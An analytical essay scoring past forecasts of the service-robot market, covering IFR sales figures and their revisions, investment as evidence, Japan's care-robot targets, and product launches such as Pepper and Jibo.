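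A forecast that extends past sales can only cover products that already sell. In 2012, too few carrier robots were sold to affect the trend. By 2016 their sales were large enough to show in the figures, and the IFR projected that 175,000 would be sold from 2016 to 2019. By the IFR's initial counts, sales passed that total by the end of 2018.

The carriers were also cheap, so the IFR's 2013 report forecast revenue much more accurately than unit sales. It projected $17.1 billion in professional sales for 2013 to 2016, or about $180,000 per robot. Actual revenue was roughly $17 billion, assuming 2013 revenue fell between that of 2012 and 2014, but the unit forecast was more than a third too low. The average professional robot cost about $213,000 in 2012 because the total included medical robots at about $1.5 million each and underwater robots at about $1 million. By 2017 the average was about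 $60,000, and logistics systems averaged about $35,000.

In the 2015 Robohub article, Frank Tobe, who owned the trade site The Robot Report, argued that the IFR's projections were very likely "seriously understated". He was right, but mostly not for the reasons he gave. He expected hundreds of thousands of sales of Pepper, a humanoid for shops, and millions of table-top home robots such as Jibo, but neither happened. He also expected faster adoption of floor cleaners in Asia, which was a good call, since worldwide sales of robot floor cleaners more than tripled between 2015 and 2018. His reasons did not include warehouse carriers, the main source of growth in professional robots.

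Vacuum and floor cleaners dominated the consumer robot market. According to Business View Magazine's *Survey* (2017), makers sold 3.6 million of them in 2015, 96% of all household robots. The IFR counted more than 11.6 million in 2018 and noted that almost every convenience store stocked them. In the IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025), robots for household tasks made up 97% of the 20.1 million consumer robots in 2024. Robot lawnmowers belong to the same group but sold in much smaller numbers, which the IFR attributed to uneven ground and short battery life.

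iRobot, which had sold over 6 million Roombas by 2012, was the obvious company to bet on if this market grew. The market grew roughly as the IFR had projected, but American makers lost ground. The IFR (2025) reports that European and Asia-Pacific companies each sold 16% more consumer robots in 2024, while sales by companies from the Americas fell by 1% because they lost market share in robot vacuums. A sound forecast of total sales was no help in picking the company that would make them.

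### Why the IFR's yearly totals do not form a series

The IFR's headline figures for service robot sales are not always comparable from year to year. The IFR's *Sales of Service Robots up 30% Worldwide* (2024) put professional sales in 2023 at more than 205,000 robots. A year later the IFR reported just over 199,000 for 2024 and called it growth of 9%, because it was comparing 2024 with a new 2023 figure of about 183,000, taken from a different set of firms.

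Müller and colleagues explain that the IFR asks suppliers for two years of sales in each survey, so it can calculate growth from a single round. Its growth rates therefore give a more like-for-like comparison than its totals do.

| Year of sale | Professional robots, first count | Same year in the next edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 24,207 | 32,939 | +36% |
| 2017 | 109,500 | 168,000 | +53% |
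| 2018 | 271,100 | 131,000 | −52% |
| 2019 | 173,000 | 93,500 | −46% |
| 2023 | 205,000 | 183,000 | −11% |
| 2024 | 199,000 | 202,000 | +1% |

Several of these figures were calculated from a growth rate or a market share and are rounded. The revised 2014 figure comes from Robohub's *IFR's two reports for 2015 show double digit growth*. The revised 2019 figure was calculated from the IFR's *Service robots hit double digit growth worldwide* (2021), which reported 131,800 robots for 2020, up 41% from 2019.

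The IFR revised its figures upward until 2017 and then sharply downward. Some of the growth in the 2010s therefore came from the IFR counting robots it had previously missed. In 2013, for example, it acknowledged that it had raised its logistics figures because more companies had reported. This makes the projections from those years look better than they should, because the IFR based them on a narrower count than the one now used to judge them. The ranges in the first table allow for part of this effect.

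Removing military and medical robots from the professional count explains little of the drop, because they made up only about 7% of the 2018 total. Inspection and maintenance robots probably explain more. They made up 39% of the 2018 count, or about 106,000 machines, many of them what the IFR called "rather low-priced standard units". In 2024 the IFR counted close to 2,800 of them and reported growth of 2,476%, which puts the 2023 figure at around 110. A likely explanation is that one or a few makers of cheap machines answered the 2019 survey and later dropped out or changed category, since customers surely did not stop buying inspection robots. The IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2021* (2021) mentions "a major clean-up" of its supplier list and a new classification scheme.

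The newest figures also need care, because growth calculated by comparing editions can differ from the growth the IFR reports. In its *Press Releases* (2026), the IFR announces that sales of professional service robots grew 24% in 2025 to almost 250,000. The previous edition counted 199,000 for 2024, which gives about the same growth rate. For consumer robots, the IFR's full press release reports growth of 37% to almost 34.2 million, which implies sales of about 25 million in 2024. The previous edition counted 20.1 million, so comparing the two editions would suggest growth of 70%.

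### A worked example: a million robots in 2022

In 2019 the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) reported that sales of professional service robots had risen 61% the previous year, to 271,100. It projected growth of 33% for 2019 and 41% for each of the next three years, which would bring annual sales to 1,019,300 in 2022.

The IFR was projecting average growth of 39% a year. Its final figure of 1,019,300 is 3.76 times the starting figure of 271,100, which over four years is a factor of 1.39 a year (the fourth root of 3.76).

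The IFR reported sales of 205,000 for 2023, up 30%, which implies about 158,000 in 2022. Comparing that with the original 271,100 would wrongly suggest that sales shrank by about 13% a year, because the IFR reported growth every year. Its figures of 32% for 2019 and 41% for 2020 almost exactly matched its projections, and its headline figures for 2021 and 2022 were 37% and 48%. Together, the four rates multiply sales by 3.77, against a projected 3.76.

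The projected growth rate looks very accurate, but the projected total was more than six times too high. Most of the error came from the starting figure, which the next edition cut to about 131,000. Applying the reported growth to that lower base gives about 494,000 robots in 2022, less than half of the projected million.

It also gives three times as many as the IFR counted. One reason may be that firms that have closed do not answer surveys. If ten firms sell 100 robots each in one year, and the next year five have closed and the other five sell 140 each, the survivors report growth of 40% while total sales have fallen by 30%. Such a survey will tend to overstate growth, and totals from a shrinking sample will be too low. Growth from the revised 131,000 to 158,000 is only about 5% a year, so the true rate for 2018 to 2022 probably lay between 5% and 39%.

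The forecast was not met, even allowing for sales by firms outside the survey. To make up the difference, those firms would have had to sell about 860,000 professional robots in 2022, more than five times as many as the surveyed firms sold combined. The 2020 edition's projection of 537,000 for 2023 was not met either.

The IFR's earlier projections assumed much less compound growth. At 11% a year, sales rise by about half in four years, and even a poor estimate of the rate causes a limited error, whereas at 41% a year sales quadruple. Any error in the starting figure carries through to the final one, and buyers also have to find uses for four times as many machines. The IFR was fairly cautious when it relied on companies' plans for existing products. Its 2019 figures, which use the same 41% for three years in a row, look like an extrapolated trend.

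### Forecasts in dollars

Investors tend to quote market forecasts in dollars. Dollar forecasts for service robots from the second half of the 2010s were less accurate than unit forecasts from the same period.

| Forecast of professional service robot revenue | Recorded by the IFR | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| IFR, 2016: $23.1 billion over 2016 to 2019 | $26 to $32 billion | Met on time |
| IFR, 2017: $27 billion over 2018 to 2020 | $21 to $27 billion | Cannot be scored |
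| IFR, 2018: $46 billion over 2019 to 2021 | $18 billion at most in the first two years | Not met |
| Müller, 2019: $38 billion in 2022 | $6.7 billion in 2020 | Not met |
| IHS: $12.8 billion in 2020 | $6.7 billion | Not met |

The forecast in the IFR's *Why service robots are booming worldwide* (2017) was met using the original counts for 2018 and 2019, but missed by about a fifth using the revised ones. Meeting the 2018 forecast would have required about $28 billion of sales in 2021 alone, four times the 2020 figure.

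Christopher Müller, the IFR's director of statistics, gave the $38 billion figure in *Market for Professional and Domestic Service Robots Booms in 2018* and expected revenue to grow by 45% a year. With about 158,000 robots sold in 2022, revenue of $38 billion would have meant an average price of around $240,000, compared with about $51,000 in 2020. Rental contracts lower yearly revenue somewhat by spreading it over later years, but the IFR counted only about 24,500 rented professional robots worldwide in 2024.

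*Professional Service Robots Infographic*, from the market research firm IHS, forecast that revenue would rise from $2.6 billion in 2015 to $12.8 billion in 2020, or about 38% a year. The IFR's figures for the same two years are $4.6 billion and $6.7 billion, or about 8% a year. IHS's 2015 figure was little more than half of the IFR's, so IHS must have counted fewer kinds of robot or fewer firms, and the two sources' totals are not strictly comparable.

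Growth rates are a fairer test, but IHS's forecast rate was too high even against the most favourable figures, which come from the IFR's older editions. In those, revenue grew from $4.6 billion in 2015 to $11.2 billion in 2019, about 25% a year. At IHS's rate, the $4.6 billion would have grown to almost $23 billion by 2020.

Market forecasts for "robots" often cover machines other than humanoid and service robots. A report by the consultancy Accenture cites two estimates of the market for collaborative robots, which are mostly factory arms designed to work safely next to people. One is $5.5 billion by 2023, with growth of 64% a year, and the other is $12 billion by 2025, with growth of 50% a year. The IFR counts these machines as industrial robots, so neither estimate covers robots for homes, hotels or hospitals. The two estimates roughly agree, since $5.5 billion growing at 50% a year for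 two years comes to about $12 billion. Their agreement is weak evidence that either is right, because research firms often start from similar interviews and company reports.

### Investment as evidence

Venture capitalists and large technology companies invested heavily in robotics in the 2010s, and analysts cited this as a reason to expect growth. In 2017 the IFR attributed the growing interest in service robots partly to the number of start-ups, which then made up 29% of all robot companies, and to large companies buying these start-ups. Grand View Research's *Service Robotics Market Analysis*, which had forecasts to 2020, noted that Apple, Amazon and Google had made significant investments.

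Investment in a robot company is some evidence that its robot will work, because investors have better information than most people. The evidence is weaker than it looks, since investors only need a good enough chance of success. Suppose an investor pays $10 million for a fifth of a start-up that will be worth $1 billion if its robot works and nothing if it doesn't. The stake would be worth $200 million if the robot works, so the investment breaks even on average at a 5% chance of success. An investor who puts the chance at 10% should buy, even though they expect the robot to fail nine times out of ten. With ten such independent investments, there is about a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. Ten well-funded robot companies are therefore not good evidence that ten kinds of robot are coming.

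Investment is also weak evidence of when a product will arrive. Some of the money pays for engineers or patents that the buyer may use for other purposes. Investors copy one another too, so ten investments may reflect only two or three independent judgements.

Google made the decade's best-known investment in robotics when it bought eight robotics companies in the second half of 2013. They included Boston Dynamics, known for its walking robots; Schaft, a Japanese humanoid maker; and Industrial Perception, whose box-unloading robot Martin Ford describes at the start of *Rise of the Robots*. Andy Rubin, who had created Android, led the group and told the New York Times that it needed a ten-year vision.

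Rubin left Google in October 2014. In 2017 its parent company, Alphabet, agreed to sell Boston Dynamics to the Japanese group SoftBank, which later sold control to the carmaker Hyundai. Alphabet closed Schaft in 2018. It tried again with Everyday Robots, a project to build a one-armed wheeled robot that could tidy and wipe tables in offices. Alphabet shut that project down in early 2023, a little before Rubin's ten years were up.

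Google made no public forecast that named a product and a date, so it can't be scored. Observers who took the purchases to mean that Google would soon sell general-purpose robots were wrong. The technology did better than Google's plans for it. Boston Dynamics began selling Spot, a four-legged inspection robot, in 2020, and later Stretch, an arm on a wheeled base that unloads boxes from lorries. Industrial Perception had demonstrated box unloading before Google bought it, and the technology took about a decade and a change of owner to become a product that warehouses could order.

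Amazon's investment in robots paid off much sooner than Google's. In 2012 Amazon paid $775 million for Kiva Systems, which made shelf-carrying robots, and it has since used them in large numbers. Kiva's robots were already working for paying customers at the time, and Amazon had its own warehouses to use them in. Google bought mostly prototypes and had no large operation that needed a walking robot. An observer in 2013 could have seen this difference, which was a better clue to the outcome than the size of either investment.

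The IFR's supplier lists show far fewer service robot start-ups in 2025 than in 2018. In its 2018 release, the IFR classified about 30% of just over 700 suppliers, or more than 200, as start-ups, meaning firms no more than five years old. The 2025 list has 944 suppliers, of which 93% are established firms and about 65 are newcomers. The IFR wrote in 2021 that many young companies disappear almost as soon as they emerge, because another firm buys them, they never finish a product, or too few customers want it.

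The IFR suggests two less gloomy reasons for the decline in start-ups. Makers of warehouse carriers became established businesses and no longer count as start-ups. Founders also moved into software, often for arms bought from industrial robot makers, and the IFR does not count such firms as robot producers. Both explanations fit the sales figures, which kept growing after the number of new firms fell. In that sense, the investors of the 2010s were right about carriers. But they had also funded many other kinds of robot, and the number of start-ups did not show which kind would sell.

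The location of the companies was also a poor guide to where most of the robots would come from. The United States had the most makers of service and medical robots in 2023, with 199 companies against 107 in China. But according to the IFR, makers in all of the Americas sold only 8,927 professional service robots that year, about 4% of the world total, while Asia-Pacific makers sold 162,284, nearly 80%. These figures count units rather than dollars and exclude surgical robots, an expensive product in which an American company leads.

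## Forecasts from the needs of ageing societies

Companies had sold almost no robots for looking after old people, so forecasters had no sales trend to extend. Governments instead reasoned that a growing number of old people and a shrinking workforce would leave too few carers, that care homes and families would therefore want robots, and that companies would build and sell them.

Japanese officials made this argument in the most detail, with yen figures and dates. They were right about the shortage of carers but wrong about how quickly it would create a market. The care technology that spread consists mainly of bed sensors and record-keeping software, neither of which is a robot under ISO's definition.

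### The shortage of carers

The Japanese government set out the argument in the *New Robot Strategy* (February 2015) of the Headquarters for Japan's Economic Revitalization, a body led by the prime minister. In October 2013, 31.9 million people in Japan, or 25.1% of the population, were 65 or older, and the number of people of working age had just dropped below 80 million. The government saw this as an opportunity, because a country that aged before the others could develop robots for old age first and then export them.

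Japan's population aged as expected. PwC's *介護テクノロジーに係る市場動向調査 報告書* (2026), a care-technology market study funded by the health ministry, reports that by October 2025 Japan had 36.21 million people over 65, 29.4% of the population, and about 73.5 million of working age. Japan's prefectures had estimated that the country would need 2.16 million care workers by the end of fiscal 2020, up from 1.9 million in 2016, according to slides from the Association for Technical Aids (2020), which promotes care equipment. In October 2023 it had 2.126 million, still fewer than the estimated need two and a half years earlier.

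Forecasts of ageing are among the most reliable, because everyone who will turn 75 in the next few decades has already been born. But they predict only how many people will need care, and a country can respond to a shortage of carers in several ways. The same slides list the government's measures, which include higher pay, wider recruitment, better retention and more foreign workers, all of which are alternatives to robots.

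### The official figures

In March 2009 a panel at Japan's economy ministry, METI, said robots providing day care and nursing would be in Japanese households in five years. Officials also expected the domestic robot market to be worth ¥6.2 trillion in 2025, with ¥4.2 trillion of it linked to care (The Japan Times, 2009).

A year later METI and its technology agency, NEDO, published a fuller projection. According to Dentsu-ho, a magazine of the advertising group Dentsu, they expected the market for all robots to grow from about ¥900 billion to ¥9.7 trillion by 2035. NEDO expected service robots to bring in ¥2.65 trillion in 2025, overtaking industrial robots at ¥1.58 trillion. Hu, an analyst at Digitimes Research who reported those two figures, also described a ministry target of 9.4 million robots for health and medical care in 2025, more than four for every care worker in Japan. Neumann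 (2016), in *Human Assistant Robotics in Japan*, gives a forecast for nursing-care robots alone, with the market growing about 17% a year from ¥16.7 billion in 2015 to ¥404.3 billion in 2035.

These forecasts were motivated by the needs of ageing societies, but their dates came from an analogy with earlier consumer goods. To estimate the service robot market, NEDO looked at how fast households had bought earlier products with similar prices and uses, and how the prices of those products had fallen, then fitted an S-shaped curve. This method was much like the analogy with the personal computer, and it assumed that a working product already existed.

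The government's 2015 strategy aimed to increase the whole robot market from ¥650 billion to ¥2.4 trillion a year by 2020 (Association for Technical Aids, 2018). The market for robots outside manufacturing was to grow from ¥60 billion to ¥1.2 trillion. The Daiwa Institute of Research (2015) pointed out that this meant creating, in five years, a market twice the size of the existing one for industrial robots, and that continuing on the current path would not be enough.

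The target for nursing-care robots was ¥50 billion. The provisional English translation attaches this figure to "surgical robots", but Japanese slides from the Association for Technical Aids show that it refers to care robots, and the NLI Research Institute (2014) had already found the same figure in an earlier government growth plan. According to a footnote in the strategy, officials calculated a "potential market" from the expected growth in demand for care and from the efficiency and savings that robots might bring. The sales target was therefore an estimate of what care homes could usefully buy if good robots existed.

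The government also wanted robots that help move people to eliminate carers' risk of back pain, and it wanted 80% of people to be willing to use care robots. In 2015, 59.8% were already willing to use them when giving care and 65.1% when receiving it, so public reluctance does not seem to have been the main obstacle.

| Forecast or target | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| METI panel: care robots in Japanese households | 2014 | Not met |
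| Japanese officials: ¥4.2 trillion robot market linked to care | 2025 | Not met |
| NEDO: service robots worth ¥2.65 trillion, more than industrial robots | 2025 | Not met |
| METI and NEDO: all robots worth ¥9.7 trillion | 2035 | Not yet due |
| Forecast in Neumann: nursing-care robots worth ¥404.3 billion | 2035 | Not yet due |
| New Robot Strategy: robots outside manufacturing worth ¥1.2 trillion | 2020 | Not met |
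| New Robot Strategy: nursing-care robots worth ¥50 billion | 2020 | Not met |
| New Robot Strategy: no risk of back pain from moving people | 2020 | Not met |

Most of these targets proved far too high, though it is somewhat harsh to score them as forecasts, because governments publish targets partly to persuade companies to invest. Japan's ¥1.2 trillion target for robots outside manufacturing was larger than worldwide revenue from professional service robots in 2020, which the IFR put at $6.7 billion, or roughly ¥700 billion. Household robots and other machines would add to the Japanese total, but not nearly enough to reach the target. NEDO's figure for 2025 fails in the same way. At the 2020 average price of about $51,000, the almost 250,000 professional service robots sold worldwide in 2025 would have brought in around ¥1.9 trillion, and Japan bought only a fraction of them.

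The verdict on the ¥50 billion figure for care robots is less certain because it rests on an estimate. By March 2019, care and medical institutions had installed more than 9,400 devices from METI's main development programme, according to the ministry's final evaluation, *「ロボット介護機器開発・導入促進事業」研究開発プロジェクト（終了時評価）の概要* (2020). If each had cost ¥780,000, the typical price of a free-standing lifting aid, the total would have been about ¥7.3 billion over several years. Most probably cost less. Other makers' products would raise the total, but to reach ¥50 billion they would have had to outsell the programme's devices many times over.

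The 2009 forecast about households also failed. METI's list of products from the programme includes only one that went on sale by the end of 2014, a bedside sensor for care homes. South Korea had hoped for a robot in every home by 2013, but NEDO found that Korean efforts to commercialise the results of the country's Ubiquitous Robotic Companion project of 2004 to 2008 had not created a new market.

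### From need to purchase

In *サービスロボットの市場発展および産業の成長に関する調査研究委員会*, a fiscal 2020 study of service robots, the Japanese machinery-industry foundation JSPMI treated it as beyond dispute that an ageing Japan must use service robots. But it observed that, outside a few fields, no large market had formed and many ventures had already ended. Mori (2020), in *ロボット産業を取り巻く近況*, likewise found it hard to say that the "robot revolution" of the 2015 strategy had happened.

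The government also paid companies to develop machines for jobs that carers had named as burdens, including lifting, toileting, bathing and watching over people with dementia. METI's main programme for this ran from 2013 to 2017 and cost ¥11.1 billion. It aimed to have 50 models on sale, and by October 2019 there were 32, of which 11 were variants of others. The most useful record of what went wrong is Mitsubishi Research Institute's *ロボット介護機器開発・標準化事業等の成果、課題及び今後の事業運営に係る分析 報告書* (2020), a review for Japan's medical research agency that also covers the first two years of the follow-up programme. Of 108 funded projects, 25 had led to a product.

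The institute surveyed the companies and received usable answers about 48 projects. In 38 of them, the company joined partly because it already had a technology it could apply, and in 26 partly because it expected a future market. The official forecasts may have helped attract companies, but most started from a technology they already had. Of the 12 companies that explained why they had stopped, seven cited technical problems and five cited a smaller market than they had assumed.

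Care homes gave the institute different reasons for not buying the machines. The machines were expensive, and many homes lost money. Residents differ so much that a machine suits only some of them, and a resident's condition can change soon after the purchase. Staff already short of time had to learn to use the machine, and if they first tried it on a resident it didn't suit, they tended to stop using it.

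Staffing rules weakened the case further. Japan's care insurance system requires homes to have a minimum number of staff for their residents. Suppose a ¥780,000 lifting aid lasts five years and saves one hour of work a day at ¥1,500 an hour. It costs ¥156,000 a year and saves about ¥550,000, an excellent investment for a home that can cut an hour from its rota. A home already at the legal minimum cannot, so the aid saves it no money. Staff may be less tired and residents may get more attention, but the insurance system may not pay the home for either. Demand for labour-saving machines can therefore be low even when there is a severe shortage of carers.

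METI later accepted much of this. *ロボット介護機器開発・標準化事業 終了時評価 技術評価報告書* (2022), its evaluation of the follow-up programme of 2018 to 2020, states that market forces work poorly in care because the insurance system governs it. The programme aimed for seven products and had two by its end, though METI expected nine by fiscal 2022 and argued that development usually takes five or six years. About 80% of the projects were monitoring, communication or record-keeping systems, including one to help SoftBank's humanoid Pepper talk with old people. Companies had largely moved away from machines that touch the person being cared for.

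### Why lifting a person is hard

In February 2015, the same month as the New Robot Strategy, the Japanese research institute RIKEN and the rubber company Sumitomo Riko presented Robear, a prototype that never became a product. The 140-kilogram machine had a wheeled base, a bear's face and two thick padded arms, which it slid under a person to lift them from a bed into a wheelchair.

A person is much harder to lift than a box of the same weight. The body bends, the weight shifts as the hips slide, and a frightened or confused resident may grab the robot or pull away. Old people's skin tears and their bones break easily, so the arms must hold firmly enough to prevent a fall while spreading the load. Factory arms are stiff, partly for precision, but stiffness is dangerous when lifting a person. Robear had rubber touch sensors and force sensors in its joints, and motors that let its arms give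 way a little when someone pushed against them.

The robot also has to stay upright. A 140-kilogram robot whose centre of mass is 30 centimetres behind its front wheels will tip forward if it holds a 60-kilogram person more than 70 centimetres in front of those wheels, because 140 × 30 = 60 × 70. If engineers halve the robot's weight to make it easier to move between beds, the limit drops to 35 centimetres, which is too short to reach across a mattress. Robear extended its legs to widen its base when lifting, and folded them in to pass through narrow spaces.

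METI's programme ran into the same conflict with a simpler machine, the indoor walking aid. It funded eight projects, and none had reached the market by 2019. An aid for a small Japanese bedroom or toilet must be compact and light, but that makes it fall over more easily. To help someone stand up, it must also follow the body as the person's weight moves forward as well as upward. The need was clear and the engineering was not especially unusual, but development still took longer than the programme's five years. PwC found four such products on sale by 2026, at a median price of ¥600,000.

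Even a machine that lifts safely may take more staff time than lifting by hand. If two carers move someone in one minute, they use two minutes of staff time. If one carer spends a minute each on fetching the machine, positioning it, doing the lift and putting it away, that takes four. The machine protects the carer's back, but at 20 lifts a day it takes 40 more minutes of staff time, and a hurried carer will probably not use it.

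The lifting aids that companies did sell avoid much of this difficulty. Some are suits that support the carer's lower back while the carer still holds the resident. With the Hug, from the Japanese company FUJI, the resident leans forward onto a support that raises them to a half-standing position. Panasonic's Resyone is a bed whose side detaches as a reclining wheelchair, so nobody has to lift the resident. A carer has to operate all of these aids.

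METI's officials had expected simple machines to do better. In its 2015 strategy, the government predicted that care homes could not afford a humanoid that could hold a person in its arms almost as a human carer does. Imazato, a METI official interviewed by Dentsu-ho, asked how many people could pay for a ¥10 million care robot and suggested a ¥100,000 power suit instead. The median price of wearable lifting aids is now ¥180,000. The prediction about humanoids has no date, so it gets no verdict, but it has held up for more than eleven years. In 2018 Rodney Brooks, reasoning from the engineering problems, forecast that a robot giving old people physical help with several different tasks would arrive no earlier than 2028.

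### Where need did bring in machines

The health ministry has surveyed how many residential and overnight care services use each kind of technology. PwC reports the latest results alongside those for fiscal 2022.

| Technology | Fiscal 2022 | Latest survey |
|---|---|---|
| Care-record and work-support systems | 10.2% | 56.4% |
| Monitoring devices | 30.0% | 47.2% |
| Data-entry aids | 11.1% | 26.2% |
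| Lifting and transfer aids | 9.7% | 15.8% |

The figures count a service as a user even if it has only one device, so they overstate how many residents benefit. PwC attributes the growth partly to subsidies. Subsidies alone cannot explain why monitoring devices are three times as common as lifting aids, because homes can claim up to ¥1 million per lifting aid, compared with ¥300,000 for most other devices.

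Monitoring sensors fit staff routines better. Staff traditionally walk round at night to check that residents are asleep and have not fallen. A sensor in the bed or on the wall can send this information to a phone without touching the resident or having to be fetched. One home told the Mitsubishi Research Institute that night visits to rooms had fallen by 85% compared with when it used pressure mats. Another had replaced four scheduled rounds, which took five hours a night, with visits only when necessary. A third spent about ¥25 million linking its sensors, call buttons and records for 60 to 70 beds and expected to recover the money in about two years.

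These are some of the best results, since the institute sought out homes that had adopted the technology. The same caution applies to a model project in which care workers spent 43% less time on indirect tasks, according to health ministry slides in the Association for Technical Aids (2020) collection. That project combined sensors, linked records, headsets, lifting aids and bath lifts, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. One operator does not use the sensors in its long-stay nursing home, because staff must go round at night to change nappies anyway, and because a motion sensor cannot easily distinguish a resident in deep sleep from one who has died.

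From 2018 the government also let homes with monitoring devices claim extra payment for night staffing on easier terms, and in 2021 it relaxed the night staffing requirement itself. Devices that saved time could then save money too. Need led to adoption once a cheap product worked and someone had a financial reason to buy it.

Lifting aids have succeeded in some homes for similar reasons. One operator installed Danish ceiling lifts, which run on a rail above the bed, because they let one carer do transfers that used to take two. The lifts stay in the room, so nobody has to fetch them. Another home uses lifting aids so that untrained recruits can move residents to an acceptable standard, which addresses the shortage of skilled carers.

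The evidence for rehabilitation is thinner. One operator told the institute that wearable walking devices had helped people with paralysis after a stroke, but gave no measurements. PwC found that several makers of walking aids had since left the market or sold the business.

METI's outside evaluators suggested in 2020 that the programme had overlooked easier work. They asked for machines that could serve meals, check medicines, clean baths and toilets, and sort laundry. Some of these jobs resemble the carrying and cleaning that service robots already did well elsewhere, and none involves holding a frail person. The evaluators also concluded that the programme had not yet had a large impact on society, which they blamed on carers and engineers poorly understanding the real problems of care.

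The government now wants 90% of care providers to use digital technology, care robots or similar equipment by 2029. Providers could reach that target with software and sensors alone. The shortage of care workers will keep growing, with an estimated 2.72 million workers needed in 2040. Experts on the Mitsubishi Research Institute's panel expected the shortage to make homes more willing to use robots, and it may, since a home that cannot fill its posts has more reason to pay for a machine. But another panel member thought homes would already be using the robots if really good ones existed.

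## Company plans and product launches

Several companies announced that good robots were nearly ready, often giving a year and a price. SoftBank said it would sell a humanoid that understood feelings. The start-up Jibo planned to sell a companion robot for the kitchen counter, and the travel company H.I.S. planned to open a hundred hotels staffed by robots.

The companies that delivered took 1.5 to 3 times as long as they had said they would, and they were even worse at predicting demand. However, Amazon beat its 2014 target for warehouse robots by half, because the robots already worked and the company was already using them.

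### What a company's date is worth

A company knows more about its robot than any outside analyst, because its engineers have watched the prototype fail and its managers decide how many people work on it and when to call it finished.

The company also gains from naming an early date. A start-up that takes orders before it has a product needs customers and investors to believe that delivery is near. Without those orders the company might not exist, while a late delivery leads only to some refunds and bad press a year or two later.

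Even honest companies will tend to announce dates that are too early, because investors and customers favor those that promise the earliest dates. Suppose five teams estimate how long they need to build the same home robot, which will really take three years. Each estimate is honest but typically wrong by about a year in either direction, and backers choose the team with the shortest one. If the errors follow a bell curve, the shortest of the five estimates is on average about 1.2 years too low, so the public hears a date that is on average less than two years away.

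A company can also meet a launch date by dropping planned features, and most of the dates in the table are launch dates or sales targets.

| Plan | Due | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank, 2014: the humanoid Pepper on sale to the Japanese public | February 2015 | Developers could buy one in February, the public in June | Met late |
| Jibo, 2014: home robots reach the first backers | End of 2015 | September 2017 | Met late |
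| Jibo: robots reach buyers outside the United States and Canada | 2016 | The company cancelled the orders | Not met |
| Moley, 2015: a robot kitchen for consumers at about £10,000 | 2017 | On sale from about 2020 at roughly £250,000 | Not met |
| H.I.S.: 100 robot hotels | 2021 | 23 in 2026 | Not met |
| H.I.S., reduced plan of 2019: 26 robot hotels in Japan | 2022 | About 20 in Japan | Not met |
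| Amazon, 2013: drones deliver small parcels to homes | 2017 to 2018 | A British trial in 2016, regular service in a few American areas from 2022 | Met in a narrower form |
| Amazon, 2014: 10,000 robots in its warehouses | End of 2014 | About 15,000 | Met early |
| OpenAI, 2016: a robot that does basic housework | No date | OpenAI closed its robotics team around 2020 | Cannot be scored |
| Honda: the humanoid ASIMO as a helper for people | No date | Honda retired it in 2022 | Cannot be scored |

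### Pepper

SoftBank, a Japanese telecoms and investment group, bought the French robot maker Aldebaran in 2012. In June 2014 it presented Pepper, a chest-high humanoid on wheels with a tablet on its chest. Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's founder, promoted the robot as having a heart. Pepper cost ¥198,000, or about $1,800, plus monthly fees, according to ABS-CBN News. With the data plan and insurance, a household would pay about ¥1.1 million over three years.

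SoftBank planned to make 1,000 Pepper robots a month, and the first batches sold out within about a minute. But demand did not last, and SoftBank stopped production in 2020 after making only 27,000, according to *SoftBank shrinks robotics business, stops Pepper production* (Nussey, Reuters). It had taken about five years to make what it had planned to make in 27 months. The 27,000 figure comes from a single unnamed source, and it overstates demand because SoftBank put many of the robots in its own mobile phone shops. The Robot Report described Pepper as losing money from the start.

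SoftBank disputed that it had abandoned Pepper. A spokeswoman told AFP, in a report carried by ABS-CBN News, that production had paused because of unsold stock and could restart at any time. She said Pepper was mainly a rental service, so it did not need many new units. That may well be true, but a rental fleet that needs few new robots is not growing, so the company's explanation and the Reuters report both point to weak demand.

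Pepper's problems were partly technical. Its main selling point was an "emotion engine", software meant to give the robot moods of its own. According to Fortune (2021), engineers found that it switched between moods too quickly and unnaturally. Nussey's sources also blamed unreliability, limited functions and clashes between the French engineers and managers in Tokyo.

A better emotion engine would probably not have saved Pepper, because the robot had no job that reduced shops' staffing needs. SoftBank rented the business version for ¥55,000 a month, enough to pay a part-time shop worker ¥900 an hour for about two hours a day. A Pepper that replaced more than two hours of work a day would therefore have saved shops money. But shop staff greet customers in between fetching stock and taking payments, so a robot that takes over only the greeting does not shorten anyone's shift.

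SoftBank executives recalled that people often asked whether Pepper could vacuum, according to Bloomberg's *SoftBank Halts Production of $1,800 Pepper Humanoid Robot* (2021). In 2018 the company launched Whiz, a commercial floor-cleaning machine with no face or arms.

### Jibo

Cynthia Breazeal, a robotics professor at MIT, began taking orders for Jibo on the crowdfunding site Indiegogo in July 2014. *JIBO, The World's First Social Robot for the Home* (Breazeal, 2014), her campaign page, describes a robot 11 inches tall with two cameras, a touchscreen and three motors that let it turn and lean. It had no arms or wheels. Jibo was meant to recognise family members, take photographs, give reminders and relay messages, and outside developers were to add more skills through an online store. Backers eventually paid about $3.7 million and ordered 4,800 robots, more than a quarter of them for developers.

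Jibo's maker repeatedly postponed delivery. The original date was "Holiday 2015", according to GeekWire. In April 2016 the company moved it to October to improve Jibo's conversation, and that September it ruled out delivery in 2016, according to The Robot Report. *Goodnight, Sweet Bot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, dates the first deliveries to September 2017. That was 17 months after the company, with a prototype and nearly two years of work since the campaign, thought it needed six more months.

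The company had the most difficulty with conversation. In August 2016 it cancelled orders from outside the United States and Canada, citing "performance latency issues", meaning that the robot took too long to respond. People usually answer each other within about a fifth of a second. Boston and Tokyo are about 10,800 kilometres apart, and light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a question sent from Tokyo to a server in Boston needs at least 0.11 seconds for the round trip. That is about half of the usual pause, before any computer starts processing the question. The company planned to build separate versions with servers in each country, but never did.

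By the time Jibo's backers received their robots, they could buy something similar for much less. Amazon had introduced its Echo smart speaker in November 2014, and GeekWire noted in 2016 that it already offered many of Jibo's advertised features, such as voice control of lights and appliances. *Goodnight, Sweet Bot* puts Jibo's list price at $899, nearly $700 more than the Echo's. Unlike the Echo, Jibo could recognize faces, and it had a body that leaned towards people and purred when they stroked its head.

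Price does not explain every failure. Anki, which made small toy-like robots, closed in 2019 despite raising a reported $180 million and charging about $250 per robot. IEEE Spectrum's *Anki, Jibo, and Kuri*, by a researcher whose own social robot company had failed, suggested that something might be wrong with the whole concept of social home robots. IEEE Spectrum also reported that a French rival, Blue Frog Robotics, promised to deliver its robot Buddy from April 2020 but first asked its backers to invest more money.

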